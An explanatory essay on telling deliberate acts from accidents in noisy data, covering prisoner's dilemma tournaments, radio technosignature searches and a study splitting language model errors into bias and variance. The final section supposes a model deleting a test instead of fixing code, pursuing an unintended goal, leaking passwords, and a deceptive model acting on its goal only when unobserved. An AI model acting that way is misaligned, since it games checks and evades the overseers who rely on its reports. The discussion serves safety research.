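*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) introduces a different approach with a British officer's story from the trenches. British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets when a salvo of shells arrived. A German climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau suggest that the British believed him because the German infantry had been peaceful until then.

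The Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), a program for playing the noisy prisoner's dilemma, judges a defection against the partner's past behaviour. It starts from the assumption that the partner plays tit-for-tat, then learns how the partner responds to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the partner responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS adopts that response as a firm rule.

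When the partner breaks a firm rule, DBS keeps the rule and starts counting violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a limit, DBS treats the change in the partner's behaviour as real and begins learning new rules. The best-performing version used a limit of four. DBS looks up to 60 rounds ahead and picks the move that should score most against a partner who follows the current rules. Against tit-for-tat, it therefore cooperates, whatever the previous moves were.

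Some tolerance is necessary because accidents cluster. With 10% noise, there is an 84% chance that a player's moves go wrong twice in a row at some point in 200 rounds. The chance is 16% for three in a row and about 2% for four.

### The 2005 tournament

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, 200 rounds per game and 10% noise. Seven finished in the top ten, the best in third place with an average of 408.0 points per game. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came 30th with 388.4, and tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2.

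The two programs that beat DBS, with 433.8 and 414.1 points, did so by colluding with other programs. Each participant could enter 20 programs, and three participants entered teams of 19 "slaves" and one "master". Team members recognised each other by a coded series of opening moves. The slaves then cooperated while their master defected, but defected against everyone else. The two leading teams averaged only 379.9 and 351.7 points per member, according to *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), a longer account of the same work. The third master exploited its slaves in only 10% of rounds, compared with 64% for the winner, perhaps because noise garbled the signals. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which describes the third team's method, acknowledges that it was not designed for noise.

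The table shows how three programs fared against the 105 that did not belong to a team. The last column applies the payoffs to Au and Nau's percentages.

| Program | Both cooperate | Only this program cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect | Points per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
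| DBS | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |

DBS kept up cooperation about as well as tit-for-two-tats, but partners took advantage of it less often. The margin is modest, and the result of a single tournament depends a good deal on which strategies enter. But DBS also had the best median score in a later tournament with 5% noise, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). It finished ahead of strategies trained by machine learning, some of them in noisy games. Without noise, it came 12th among the same 176 strategies, according to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023).

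### How many defections to forgive

DBS counts violations without calculating any probabilities, but Bayes' rule shows how strongly such a count indicates a real change. Suppose noise flips 10% of moves, and there is a 2% chance that a partner who has always cooperated has now turned to steady defection. A partner who has changed defects 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one who hasn't. Each defection therefore multiplies the odds of a real change by nine, which is 2.2 nats of evidence.

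| Defections in a row | Odds of a real change | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| 1 | 18 to 98 | 16% |
| 2 | 162 to 98 | 62% |
| 3 | 1,458 to 98 | 94% |
| 4 | 13,122 to 98 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 118,098 to 98 | 99.9% |

After one defection, an accident is still by far the more likely explanation, but after two, a real change is more likely. The best version of DBS waited longer than that to retaliate, which makes sense because the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. Cooperating for one more round with a partner who has turned hostile loses about 1 point. Retaliating against an innocent partner may lead to mutual defection, which loses 2 points a round and, in Au and Nau's experience, is hard to escape. With 100 rounds left, the player could lose 200 points, and so should retaliate only when the odds of a real change are above 200 to 1, which takes five defections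 in a row. With five rounds left, three would be enough. The false alarm is the worse mistake here, whereas for the walker who heard a rustle in the grass it was the miss.

A cooperative move divides the odds by nine, so two defections followed by one cooperation leave the probability of a change at 16%. DBS would reset its count to zero, which is more forgiving than the evidence warrants, and *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* suggests that a statistical test would work better than a simple count. The calculation also leaves out a third explanation, that noise may have flipped the player's own last move and the partner is retaliating. DBS treats a short retaliation like an accident, so it usually doesn't prolong the exchange of defections.

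Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built a program that infers the partner's intended moves by Bayes' rule. They also worked out how many defections such a program should forgive. Suppose it looks at $h$ rounds, the noise rate is $\varepsilon$, and a cooperative partner stays cooperative from one round to the next with probability $p$. It should put down to noise at most

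$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{2}\left(h + \frac{\ln\big(p^h/(1-p^h)\big)}{\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)}\right)\right\rfloor$$

defections, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each cooperation cancels one defection, so if the partner was as likely to be cooperative as hostile to begin with, the limit is half the rounds. A more trusted partner gets a higher limit.

Against tit-for-tat, the program did better than a similar program that treated every move as intentional, but it had an unfair advantage because Mahadew and Shock gave it the true noise rate. It scored slightly worse against Pavlov, which rewards a player who is quick to exploit it.

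When two copies of the program played each other, cooperation collapsed as noise rose from 10% to 15%, until both players cooperated in only a quarter of rounds. The program could still recognise accidents at 15% noise, since a steadily cooperative partner would stay within the limit of two defections in five rounds 97% of the time, and a steadily hostile one only 3% of the time. But noise had provoked one copy into retaliating, and the other correctly inferred that its partner now meant to defect. The defections that followed the first accident were intentional, so classifying each move correctly did not stop the retaliation.

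### Showing people what their partner intended

People also become more tolerant when they know accidents happen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* reports experiments in which noise flipped one move in eight. Where the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile, players cooperated 63% to 77% of the time just after a partner's first defection, versus 13% to 42% in comparable games without noise. Many said they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt and retaliated only after two or three defections.

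If those players were trying to work out what their partner had intended, they should not need to be patient when they are told. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, showed some players both the move their partner had chosen and the move that was carried out. Cooperating gave the partner either 1.5 or 4 times what it cost the player. The table shows how often players cooperated.

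| Benefit of cooperating | Noise, intended move hidden | Noise, intended move shown | No noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times the cost | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times the cost | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see their partner's intended move, cooperation returned to at least roughly its level without noise. If the intended and actual moves differed, players' next choice matched the intention 82% of the time. Players also used simpler strategies that looked back only one round, which is consistent with their having used longer memories to infer intentions. Some players still responded to the actual move. When the benefit of cooperation was low, about 15% followed a strategy that counted accidental defections against a partner. When it was high, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

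In this research, "intention" means only the option a player picked before noise could change it. Experimenters could read it from the computer's records without asking what the player felt or believed. Programs also have intentions by this definition. One program in the 2005 tournament chose every move at random, and its defections counted as "intended" unless noise had produced them, even though they served no goal. An intended defection is therefore not necessarily purposeful in the fuller sense of being best explained by an outcome. Knowing that a move was intended also does not reveal its purpose. A player may defect to exploit a partner or to punish one, and the colluding teams used some of their opening moves as a password.

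How intentional a bad result seems can depend on how the randomness behind it is described. Rand and colleagues described the same kind of random mechanism to 96 people either as an error that changed a player's move or as a lottery attached to the choice. They asked how intentional a bad result was when the player had chosen the cooperative option. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated it 2.27 when they read about an error and 3.33 for a lottery.

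### Hiding defections in the noise

A patient player is open to exploitation. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that usually plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation. DBS cannot tell these defections from accidents, because they rarely come in long runs.

Suppose noise flips 10% of moves and the hypocrite deliberately defects in 10% of rounds. The partner will see defections in 18% of rounds, compared with 10% from noise alone. The total is less than 20% because noise turns a few of the deliberate defections into cooperation. Against a partner who always tries to cooperate, the hypocrite gains about 30 points over 200 rounds and the partner loses about 50. That gain is larger than the gap between DBS and tit-for-tat in the tournament.

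An observer who looks only at the overall defection rate can detect this hypocrite, but slowly. Each round provides about 0.03 nats of evidence on average, so going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes around 156 rounds, which is most of the game. A hypocrite who chose to defect in only 1% of rounds would gain about 3 points a game, and detecting it would take about 13,000 rounds.

These figures assume that the observer knows the noise rate. Otherwise the first hypocrite looks like an honest player whose moves go wrong 18% of the time. Provoking the partner would help to tell the two apart. Noise flips moves in both directions, so when an honest player with 18% noise tries to retaliate, 18% of the retaliations should come out as cooperation, compared with 10% for the hypocrite. But the observer would have to defect to provoke the partner, who can't tell whether a defection is a test or an attack.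 *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* gives a similar reason for not having DBS probe its partners, which is that a defection made as an experiment could damage the relationship.

Fudenberg and colleagues report that a few players tried the hypocrite's trick, cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partners would blame the noise. Observers soon recognise steady defection as deliberate, as the table of odds shows, but scattered defections leave a doubt that more watching does not remove. With 10% noise and 10% deliberate defections, half of the observed defections are accidents. Even a partner certain of the hypocrite's strategy could do no better than chance at judging whether a particular defection was deliberate.

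## A radio signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, who knows there is a partner, a radio astronomer who picks up an odd signal doesn't know whether anyone sent it. The astronomer can't find out by interfering with the sender and watching for a response, because even from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, that would take more than eight years, counting the trip both ways. Astronomers therefore look for technosignatures, observable traces of technology that could reveal intelligent life beyond Earth.

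On 29 April 2019, astronomers were watching Proxima Centauri for flares with the Murriyang radio telescope at Parkes, Australia. Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for technosignatures, ran its own software on the same data and found a signal near 982 MHz. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the investigation. The signal, blc1, was less than 4 Hz wide and drifted slowly upwards in frequency for five hours. It appeared in five half-hour observations of the star, but not when the telescope pointed elsewhere.

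### Why the signal stood out

The signal's narrow width suggested that it came from technology. Natural radio sources contain many atoms or electrons moving at different speeds, which spreads their emission over a range of frequencies. For a gas to emit a line only 4 Hz wide at 982 MHz, its atoms would all have to approach the telescope at the same speed to within about 1 metre per second. Sheikh and colleagues know of no natural source that could emit such a narrow line, but a radio transmitter can easily do so.

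The drift suggested that the transmitter was not on the ground nearby. The received frequency should stay constant if a transmitter is fixed relative to the telescope, but it will drift if the transmitter accelerates towards or away from it. The initial drift, about 0.03 Hz per second, corresponds to an acceleration of about 1 centimetre per second per second. The drift rate also changed smoothly, as it would for a transmitter on a rotating or orbiting planet. The signal lasted five hours, longer than any interference the team had seen from a satellite or aircraft.

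The most impressive evidence was the signal's absence when the telescope pointed elsewhere. Between observations of the star, the telescope turned for five minutes to other objects, mostly quasars. Nearby interference usually reaches a telescope wherever it points. The five-minute observations were less sensitive and the quasars added radio noise, but this should have reduced the signal-to-noise ratio only to about a third, leaving the signal visible.

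### Tracing the signal to electronics

The equipment had worked normally, and Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency, which lies in a band reserved for aircraft. The team then calculated the frequency drift that various moving transmitters would produce. No vehicle could have moved fast enough to match blc1's drift and still stayed in range for as long as the signal lasted. No known satellite or space probe fitted either. An observer who stopped after eliminating these obvious local explanations might have concluded that the signal came from the star.

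Sheikh and colleagues instead looked for similar signals at other frequencies. They found 111 that appeared at the same time as blc1 and drifted in proportion to it. The software had already rejected them all because they also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star. Of these, 36 followed very similar curves to blc1 over the whole five hours. Another 310 signals drifted downwards at a matching rate, and 27 of them were mirror images of blc1.

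Electronics can produce mirror images through intermodulation, in which two signals mix and create new ones at sums and differences of multiples of their frequencies. Suppose a steady signal at 1,000 MHz mixes with one at 100 MHz that drifts up by 1 Hz. Their sum, at 1,100 MHz, also drifts up by 1 Hz, but their difference, at 900 MHz, drifts down by 1 Hz. If intermodulation produced the mirror images, a strong, steady signal should have appeared between the lookalikes and their mirror images. The team predicted the frequencies of three such signals. They found two, at 1,200 and 1,400 MHz, within a few hertz of the predictions, but only a very faint signal at the third frequency.

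The frequency spacing between signals was further evidence. Digital devices keep time with clock oscillators, and the spacings in two groups of lookalikes fitted an oscillator at 2.000004 MHz. The frequency differences between blc1 and three other lookalikes were also whole multiples of this frequency, to within about 100 Hz. The chance of an unrelated signal being that close to a multiple from any one lookalike is only about 1 in 10,000. The team tried several kinds of spacing, which makes a chance match somewhat more likely, but the same oscillator frequency had already fitted groups that did not include blc1.

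The team also found five fainter signals like blc1 near 982 MHz on other days, and at least three of these were clearly interference. They concluded that blc1 was interference too, but did not identify the devices responsible.

Blc1 and its lookalikes varied in strength over time, each in its own way, and blc1 happened to be too weak to detect whenever the telescope turned away. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because the software selected signals with this pattern. If each of the 64 related signals had only a 2% chance of fading at all the right times, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

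### Ten checks for the next signal

Sheikh and colleagues turned their investigation into a list of ten checks, to use once astronomers have ruled out known natural sources.

| Check | What it can rule out | Result for blc1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Equipment | A fault in the telescope or recorder | No fault |
| 2. Faint traces off target | Interference too weak for the software to notice | No clear trace |
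| 3. Catalogued interference | A known transmitter | None at that frequency |
| 4. Drift of human technology | Vehicles, aircraft, satellites, probes and unstable electronics | Only electronics could fit |
| 5. Drift expected from the target | A transmitter that moves with the star | Did not fit, though one on a planet might |
| 6. Archived observations | A local source that comes and goes | Fainter versions on other days |
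| 7. Other frequencies | Equipment that produces several copies | 36 lookalikes and 27 mirror images |
| 8. A common cause | An accidental resemblance to those copies | Matching drifts and spacings |
| 9. Origin of the copies | A whole family of signals from the target | Copies also appeared off target |
| 10. Repeat observations | A source at the target that transmits steadily | Nothing in about 70 hours |

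The signal, blc1, was still unexplained after the first five checks, and the next four provided the explanation. The tenth check could not have explained it alone, because a real sender might have stopped transmitting.

The astronomers were right that blc1 came from technology, but nobody had meant to send it. The signal at 982 MHz was a by-product of oscillators built to keep time in electronic equipment. A similar by-product of alien electronics would still reveal intelligent life. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes traces of technology not intended as communication, some of which might outlast the civilisation that made them.

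### The first pulsar: regular but natural

In 1967, astronomers at Cambridge considered an artificial origin for a signal that turned out to be natural. Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student, noticed "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. It kept returning from the same place among the stars, and a faster recorder showed extremely regular pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. Bell Burnell (1979), in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, calls them the signals most suggestive of an intelligent origin in the history of radio astronomy.

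Penny's *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (2013) reconstructs what happened next from letters and recollections. The group had nicknamed the source "little green men" as a joke, but some of its leaders took the idea of an alien signal seriously for about three weeks, partly because each pulse seemed to occupy a narrow band of frequencies that swept downwards, much like a military radar pulse.

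Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, reasoned that a civilisation would probably live on a planet, whose motion around its star would affect when the pulses arrived. If the planet had an orbit like the Earth's, seen edge-on, the pulses could have drifted up to 45 seconds from a steady clock over the 25 days that Hewish timed them. After correcting for the Earth's own motion, he found no sign of an orbit. Meanwhile, Bell discovered a second source in another part of the sky. She thought it very unlikely that two civilisations would signal to the Earth at the same time and on the same improbable frequency.

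Hewish's test was evidence only against senders on planets. Bell's argument assumed that the senders acted independently, but one civilisation could have built several beacons. A third finding gave a natural explanation for the resemblance to radar. Gas between the stars slows low frequencies more than high ones, so a pulse emitted at all frequencies at once arrives as a sweep from high to low frequency.

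By the first week of January, the group had dropped the idea of an intelligent sender, although Hewish did not think of neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, until the middle of the month. They were right to drop it, because a steady rhythm is not evidence of purpose, and most of the signal's other seemingly artificial features now had another explanation. Shostak, in *SETI and Intelligent Design*, adds that a pulsar would be a wasteful transmitter, because it spreads its energy over the whole radio spectrum and its regular pulses convey no information.

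### The Wow! signal: seen once

The pulsar kept pulsing while the Cambridge group tested their ideas, but no one has again detected the Wow! signal, which the Big Ear telescope in Ohio picked up on 15 August 1977. It lasted at least 72 seconds, the time a point in the sky took to drift through the telescope's view. Every 12 seconds the computer printed one character for the signal's strength, using letters for numbers above 9, which produced the sequence 6EQUJ5. The strength rose to 30 times the usual variation in the noise and fell again, as expected for a distant source crossing the view. Big Ear looked at each part of the sky twice, about three minutes apart, but recorded the signal only once.

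Chance is not a serious explanation, because random noise in the receiver seldom exceeded 6 on the same scale. The remaining explanations are a natural source, human interference and an alien transmitter.

The signal was close to 1,420 MHz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms naturally emit radio waves. Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and Zuluaga (2024) note in *Arecibo Wow! I* that this has long seemed a logical choice for interstellar communication, since any technological civilisation would know it. But hydrogen clouds also emit at this frequency, and Big Ear's receiver covered only half a megahertz around it, so anything the telescope detected would have been close to 1,420 MHz.

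The signal's width is also weaker evidence than blc1's was. Each of Big Ear's channels was 10,000 Hz wide, about 2,500 times the width of blc1. Radio emission from a gas cloud whose atoms differ in speed by 2 kilometres per second could fit into one channel.

Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Arecibo Wow! II*, reanalysed photographs of the original printouts of the 1977 Wow! signal. They found that the signal was several times stronger than the usual estimate. Its frequency was about 0.27 MHz higher, mainly because earlier researchers had assumed that the receiver's channels ran in the opposite order. They traced weaker, similar signals in the same records to small, cold hydrogen clouds. They think that a brief burst of radiation, perhaps from a highly magnetised neutron star, made such a cloud flare up. *Astrophysical positronium and Dicke superradiance* (2026) supports one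 version of this idea with calculations showing that hydrogen atoms in space could emit together in a sudden burst. Nobody has yet identified the cloud or the source of the radiation.

Méndez and colleagues found no satellite or television station that could explain the signal. They calculated that random interference would mimic the rise and fall of a distant source about once in a billion times. That figure assumes each of the six readings was independent and equally likely to take any of 32 values. Interference that varied smoothly would produce such a curve far more often, and blc1 showed that interference can follow a telescope's schedule by chance. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, still thinks human interference is the most likely explanation, according to National Geographic's *This mysterious radio signal has puzzled astronomers for nearly 50 years* (2026).

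In October 2026, BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Have astronomers finally found the true cause of the Wow! signal?* reported that the signal had "turned out not to be aliens". Méndez and colleagues write more cautiously that their revised measurements may help to confirm or refute the hydrogen-cloud hypothesis. A natural cause seems plausible, but the evidence shows only that such a flare could happen.

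The lack of a repeat does not rule out a transmitter either. Kipping and Gray (2022), in *Could the "Wow" signal have originated from a stochastic repeating beacon?*, considered a source that switches on at irregular intervals. In the best-fitting version, Big Ear's record had a probability of 32%, so seeing the signal only once would not have been surprising. They estimate that ruling out such a source with high confidence would take another 62 days of observation. No amount of observation could rule out a source that transmitted only once.

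### Messages that look like noise

Testing a signal's content by its entropy, the average amount of information in each symbol, is not a reliable way to recognise a message. A signal can have the same entropy with or without one, as the examples below show. In these examples, a receiver records whether a pulse arrives in each time slot.

| Entropy per slot | Without a message | With a message |
| --- | --- | --- |
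| 0 bits | A natural source that pulses in every slot | A beacon that does the same, meaning "we are here" |
| 0.5 bits | Random pulses in 11% of slots | An efficient code with every symbol sent twice |
| 1 bit | Random pulses in half the slots | An efficient code with no repetition |

A signal that compresses well has a pattern, but it may not have a sender. In the middle row, an observer could tell the two apart by noticing that the symbols come in pairs. In the other two rows, even a perfect record of the pulses would not help.

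In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore apply this idea to light and radio waves. They imagine a sender who has a fixed average energy for each message and wants to convey as much information as possible. Each message corresponds to one possible state of the radiation inside a box with mirrored walls, and the sender transmits the message by opening one end of the box.

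To convey the most information, the sender should make the probabilities of the states as even as the energy budget allows. A state $i$ with energy $E_i$ should then have probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/T}}$$

where $T$ depends on the budget. The same formula describes radiation in an oven at temperature $T$, because physicists define the entropy of heat in the same way as the information in a message. To a receiver who doesn't know the code, the most efficient transmission therefore looks exactly like thermal radiation, the glow of a warm object. Any regularity that gave it away would mean that the sender could have packed in more information.

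The signal looks exactly like thermal radiation only if the sender aims at a known receiver that can record exactly where each photon arrives. The best spectrum for a broadcast to unknown listeners has a different shape. At low frequencies, the broadcast stays about equally intense as the frequency doubles, whereas ordinary thermal radiation becomes four times as intense, so an astronomer could in principle notice the difference. Lachmann and colleagues also stress that this is a thought experiment, and they don't show how to build such a transmitter.

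Their result is bad news for anyone hoping to eavesdrop. But a sender who wants strangers to notice has no reason to use an efficient code they don't know, and would do better to put all the power into a narrow tone, which is what most searches look for. According to an article on Counterbalance, success probably depends on a deliberate broadcast, because advanced civilisations may leak little radio energy.

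### What a search assumes about senders

The philosopher Elliott Sober has criticised arguments that living things must have had a designer because they are so unlikely to have arisen by chance. A low probability under chance is not enough, because a likelihood ratio also requires the probability that a designer would have made, say, the human eye. That probability depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. Someone who assumes that the designer wanted eyes is choosing the goal to fit the observation, as with Dennett's example of a lectern that is said to want to stay where it is. Sober argues that assumptions about the designer need independent support.

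Advocates of intelligent design have defended their reasoning by citing the search for alien signals, saying that astronomers also infer intelligence from complexity. Shostak replies that astronomers are looking for a very simple tone in a place where nature is not known to produce one. His reply addresses the first half of the ratio, but astronomers still need to assume something about the second.

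Suppose nature and interference together produce a convincing tone in one observation in 10,000. One astronomer assumes that senders aim beacons at the Earth, so that an observation of an inhabited system has a 10% chance of finding a tone. A tone then multiplies the odds of a sender by about 1,000. If another astronomer assumes that senders use efficient codes and leak a tone in only one observation in a million, the same tone divides those odds by about 100. An astronomer who assumes nothing about senders can't calculate how a tone changes the odds.

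The first astronomer's assumption has some independent support, because people build narrowband transmitters and have deliberately sent signals into space, but humans are only one example. Assumptions about senders also affect how to interpret a search that finds nothing, since it is evidence only against senders who would have produced the kind of signal it was designed to detect.

Many searches have focused on frequencies from 1.42 to 1.66 GHz, the "water hole" between natural emissions from hydrogen and hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule. *SETI Scientists Think Alien Signals Could Be Hiding in Old Telescope Data* (Phelan, 2026) reports a search well outside that range, in archived data from the ALMA telescope in Chile.

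### Looking directly away from the Sun

In *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point*, Gerrard and Sheikh (2026) spell out their assumptions about senders in unusual detail. They look for what game theorists call a Schelling point, a choice two parties can settle on without communicating because it stands out to each of them. Human astronomers find many planets by watching stars dim as planets pass in front of them. Aliens in the right part of the sky could discover the Earth the same way, when it crosses the Sun once a year. They might then time a beacon to reach us during a crossing, when they would be at the anti-solar point, the position directly opposite the Sun in our sky.

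This plan assumes that the aliens use the same method of finding planets, think Earth is worth contacting and allow for the time their signal takes to arrive. They must also send a narrow tone at a frequency the survey covers. The survey uses 28 dishes of the Allen Telescope Array in California to form two beams, one aimed at the anti-solar point and one slightly to the side. A signal from the anti-solar point should be much stronger in the first beam, while local interference should usually appear in both.

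By 12 September 2026, the survey had covered about 12% of the positions it needs. The team had analysed 84 of 126 observing sessions, with these results:

| Stage | Signals remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow, drifting signals that the software found | 168,721,405 |
| After removing frequencies with heavy interference | 74,834,124 |
| After comparing the two beams | 27,178,030 |
| Plotted for people to inspect | 11,212 |
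| Classified so far | 8,473 |
| Classified as signals of interest | 25 |

The 25 signals came from ten positions in the sky, and the team plans to observe all ten again. None is yet good evidence of a sender. Among so many signals, some interference would probably pass every filter, as blc1 did. Fourteen of the 25 came from one position in a single session and lay within about 0.1 MHz of each other, so they might belong to a family of interfering signals like the one around blc1. One frequency also appeared at two positions.

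The filters could also have removed a real beacon, because the team ignored about 14% of the recorded frequencies for most of the analysis. Repeat observations will be hard to interpret because each position lies opposite the Sun only once a year. A sender who followed the survey's reasoning would be silent if the astronomers looked again a month later.

As of late 2026, no search has identified an extraterrestrial technosignature. Telescopes and software have improved greatly, but Prabu, DeBoer and colleagues (2026) find in *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures* that satellites are making the results harder to interpret. They estimate that satellites' share of a typical telescope's view roughly doubled between 2008 and 2025. Satellite signals can be narrow, drift in frequency and come from one place in the sky, so these features are becoming weaker evidence of a distant sender.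 Prabu and colleagues recommend searching from the far side of the Moon, where the Moon blocks radio signals from the Earth.

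## Errors of language models: misdirected aims or random failure

Researchers can ask a language model the same question as often as they like, whereas astronomers couldn't make the Wow! signal repeat. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It normally picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and a new conversation can start with no record of earlier ones.

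Suppose a model is asked to fix a program and deletes one of the tests instead. It may have been pursuing a goal that nobody intended, such as getting the remaining tests to pass by any means. Or it may have lost track of the task, and would do something different next time. The difference matters for safety because a model with the wrong goal may get better at reaching it as its abilities grow, whereas random slips should become rarer.

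### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. With squared distances, the two parts add up to the whole error:

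$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means its errors are all inconsistent. The researchers later renamed the measure "error-incoherence", after critics complained that the first name suggested muddled thinking in general.

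Take a question with four options, of which A is right. Write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer B as (0, 1, 0, 0). A model that always answers B has a squared bias of 2 and no variance, so it scores 0. A model that guesses has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives

$$\text{bias}^2 = \left(1-\tfrac14\right)^2 + 3\times\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 = 0.75$$

Each guess is also 0.75 away from that average, so the variance is 0.75 and the score is 0.75 divided by 1.5, or 0.5. Pure guessing scores less than 1 because even a guesser's average answer is wrong.

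For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a logarithmic measure instead. The cost of an answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right option. A plain wrong letter gives the right option no probability at all, which would make the cost infinite. The researchers therefore replace zero with about one in a trillion, and each wrong letter costs about 27.6 nats. The two measures can give very different scores:

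| How the model answers | Score with squared error | Score with the logarithmic measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Any wrong letter, but never the right one | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Guesses among all four letters | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The logarithmic measure does classify errors from guessing as almost entirely random. But a model that deliberately avoided the right answer and varied its wrong ones would also seem to fail mostly at random. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies the problem shown in the last row. Whenever a model's most common answer is right, the measure counts nearly all of its error as variance, even if the model makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong.

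The score also depends on the form of the answer. The main results for the commercial models come from prompts that asked for a probability for each option. A model that always replied "25% each" would have no variance and score 0, although its answers would contain no more information about the correct option than those of the guesser who scores 0.93.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Much stronger models have appeared since. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the repairs, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each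 attempt passed.

The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of models' error on the questions they reasoned about longest and on repairs that took more steps. But models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the original paper's conclusion underdetermined.

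The researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had a much larger share of variance, though it was about as accurate as the shorter half, so the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model may reason for longer after it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of variance fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length is more a symptom of scattered errors than a cause.

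Errors did not consistently become more or less random as models grew. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic with size. Errors on the hardest questions became somewhat more random, but this trend was noisy and did not appear in Llama 3 models.

Two other results point towards more randomness, but neither measures the errors of full-sized language models. In one, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. In the other, an earlier survey, people judged the more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. Only five people ranked intelligence and six ranked coherence, so this is weak evidence about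 how any of them behave.

The problem with the logarithmic measure might explain part of the trend on hard questions. As larger models go from usually wrong to usually right, nearly all of their remaining error on those questions counts as variance. The problem is less likely to explain the effect of reasoning length, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

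Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. Averaging several attempts can reduce random failures. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging would not correct a wrong goal, and it is seldom possible when an action can't be undone.

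### What a consistent error can and cannot show

Splitting a language model's errors into bias and variance separates regular behaviour from noise, but it does not show whether a goal produced the regular behaviour. Bias can come from an unintended goal, a false belief or a fixed habit. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date every time, so its error is all bias even though it comes from ignorance.

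Kinne (2026) makes a related objection in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*. A model's answers may stay consistent with each other while gradually becoming less accurate, which is neither random failure nor pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne founded a company that sells a method for detecting such drift, and gives no example of a language model that drifted this way. But the objection is logically sound, because consistency alone doesn't show why an answer is wrong.

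Critics also pointed out that a rock is perfectly consistent, as is a broken model that always gives the same output. One of the researchers agreed about the broken model, but replied that the score is undefined for a rock until someone assigns the rock an objective and a way to compare what it does with the right outcome. The reply is correct, but it means that a low score is not evidence of a goal.

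Another objection is that a few systematic errors may matter more than all the random ones. Suppose an assistant garbles one email in fifty at random and, once a year, sends the company's passwords to the same outsider. Nearly all its errors are random, but leaking the passwords does most of the damage. The researcher replied that a model with little bias would still be safer, because any unintended goal would probably differ between copies of the model and between occasions. That may be true of most unintended behaviour, but it doesn't help with a rare act that is the same every time.

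A goal may also affect behaviour only in some situations. A deceptive model might answer science questions honestly and act on its goal only when it thought nobody was checking. The researcher answered that deception is a clear case of bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. But it would count as bias only in a test that included situations where the model acts on its goal.

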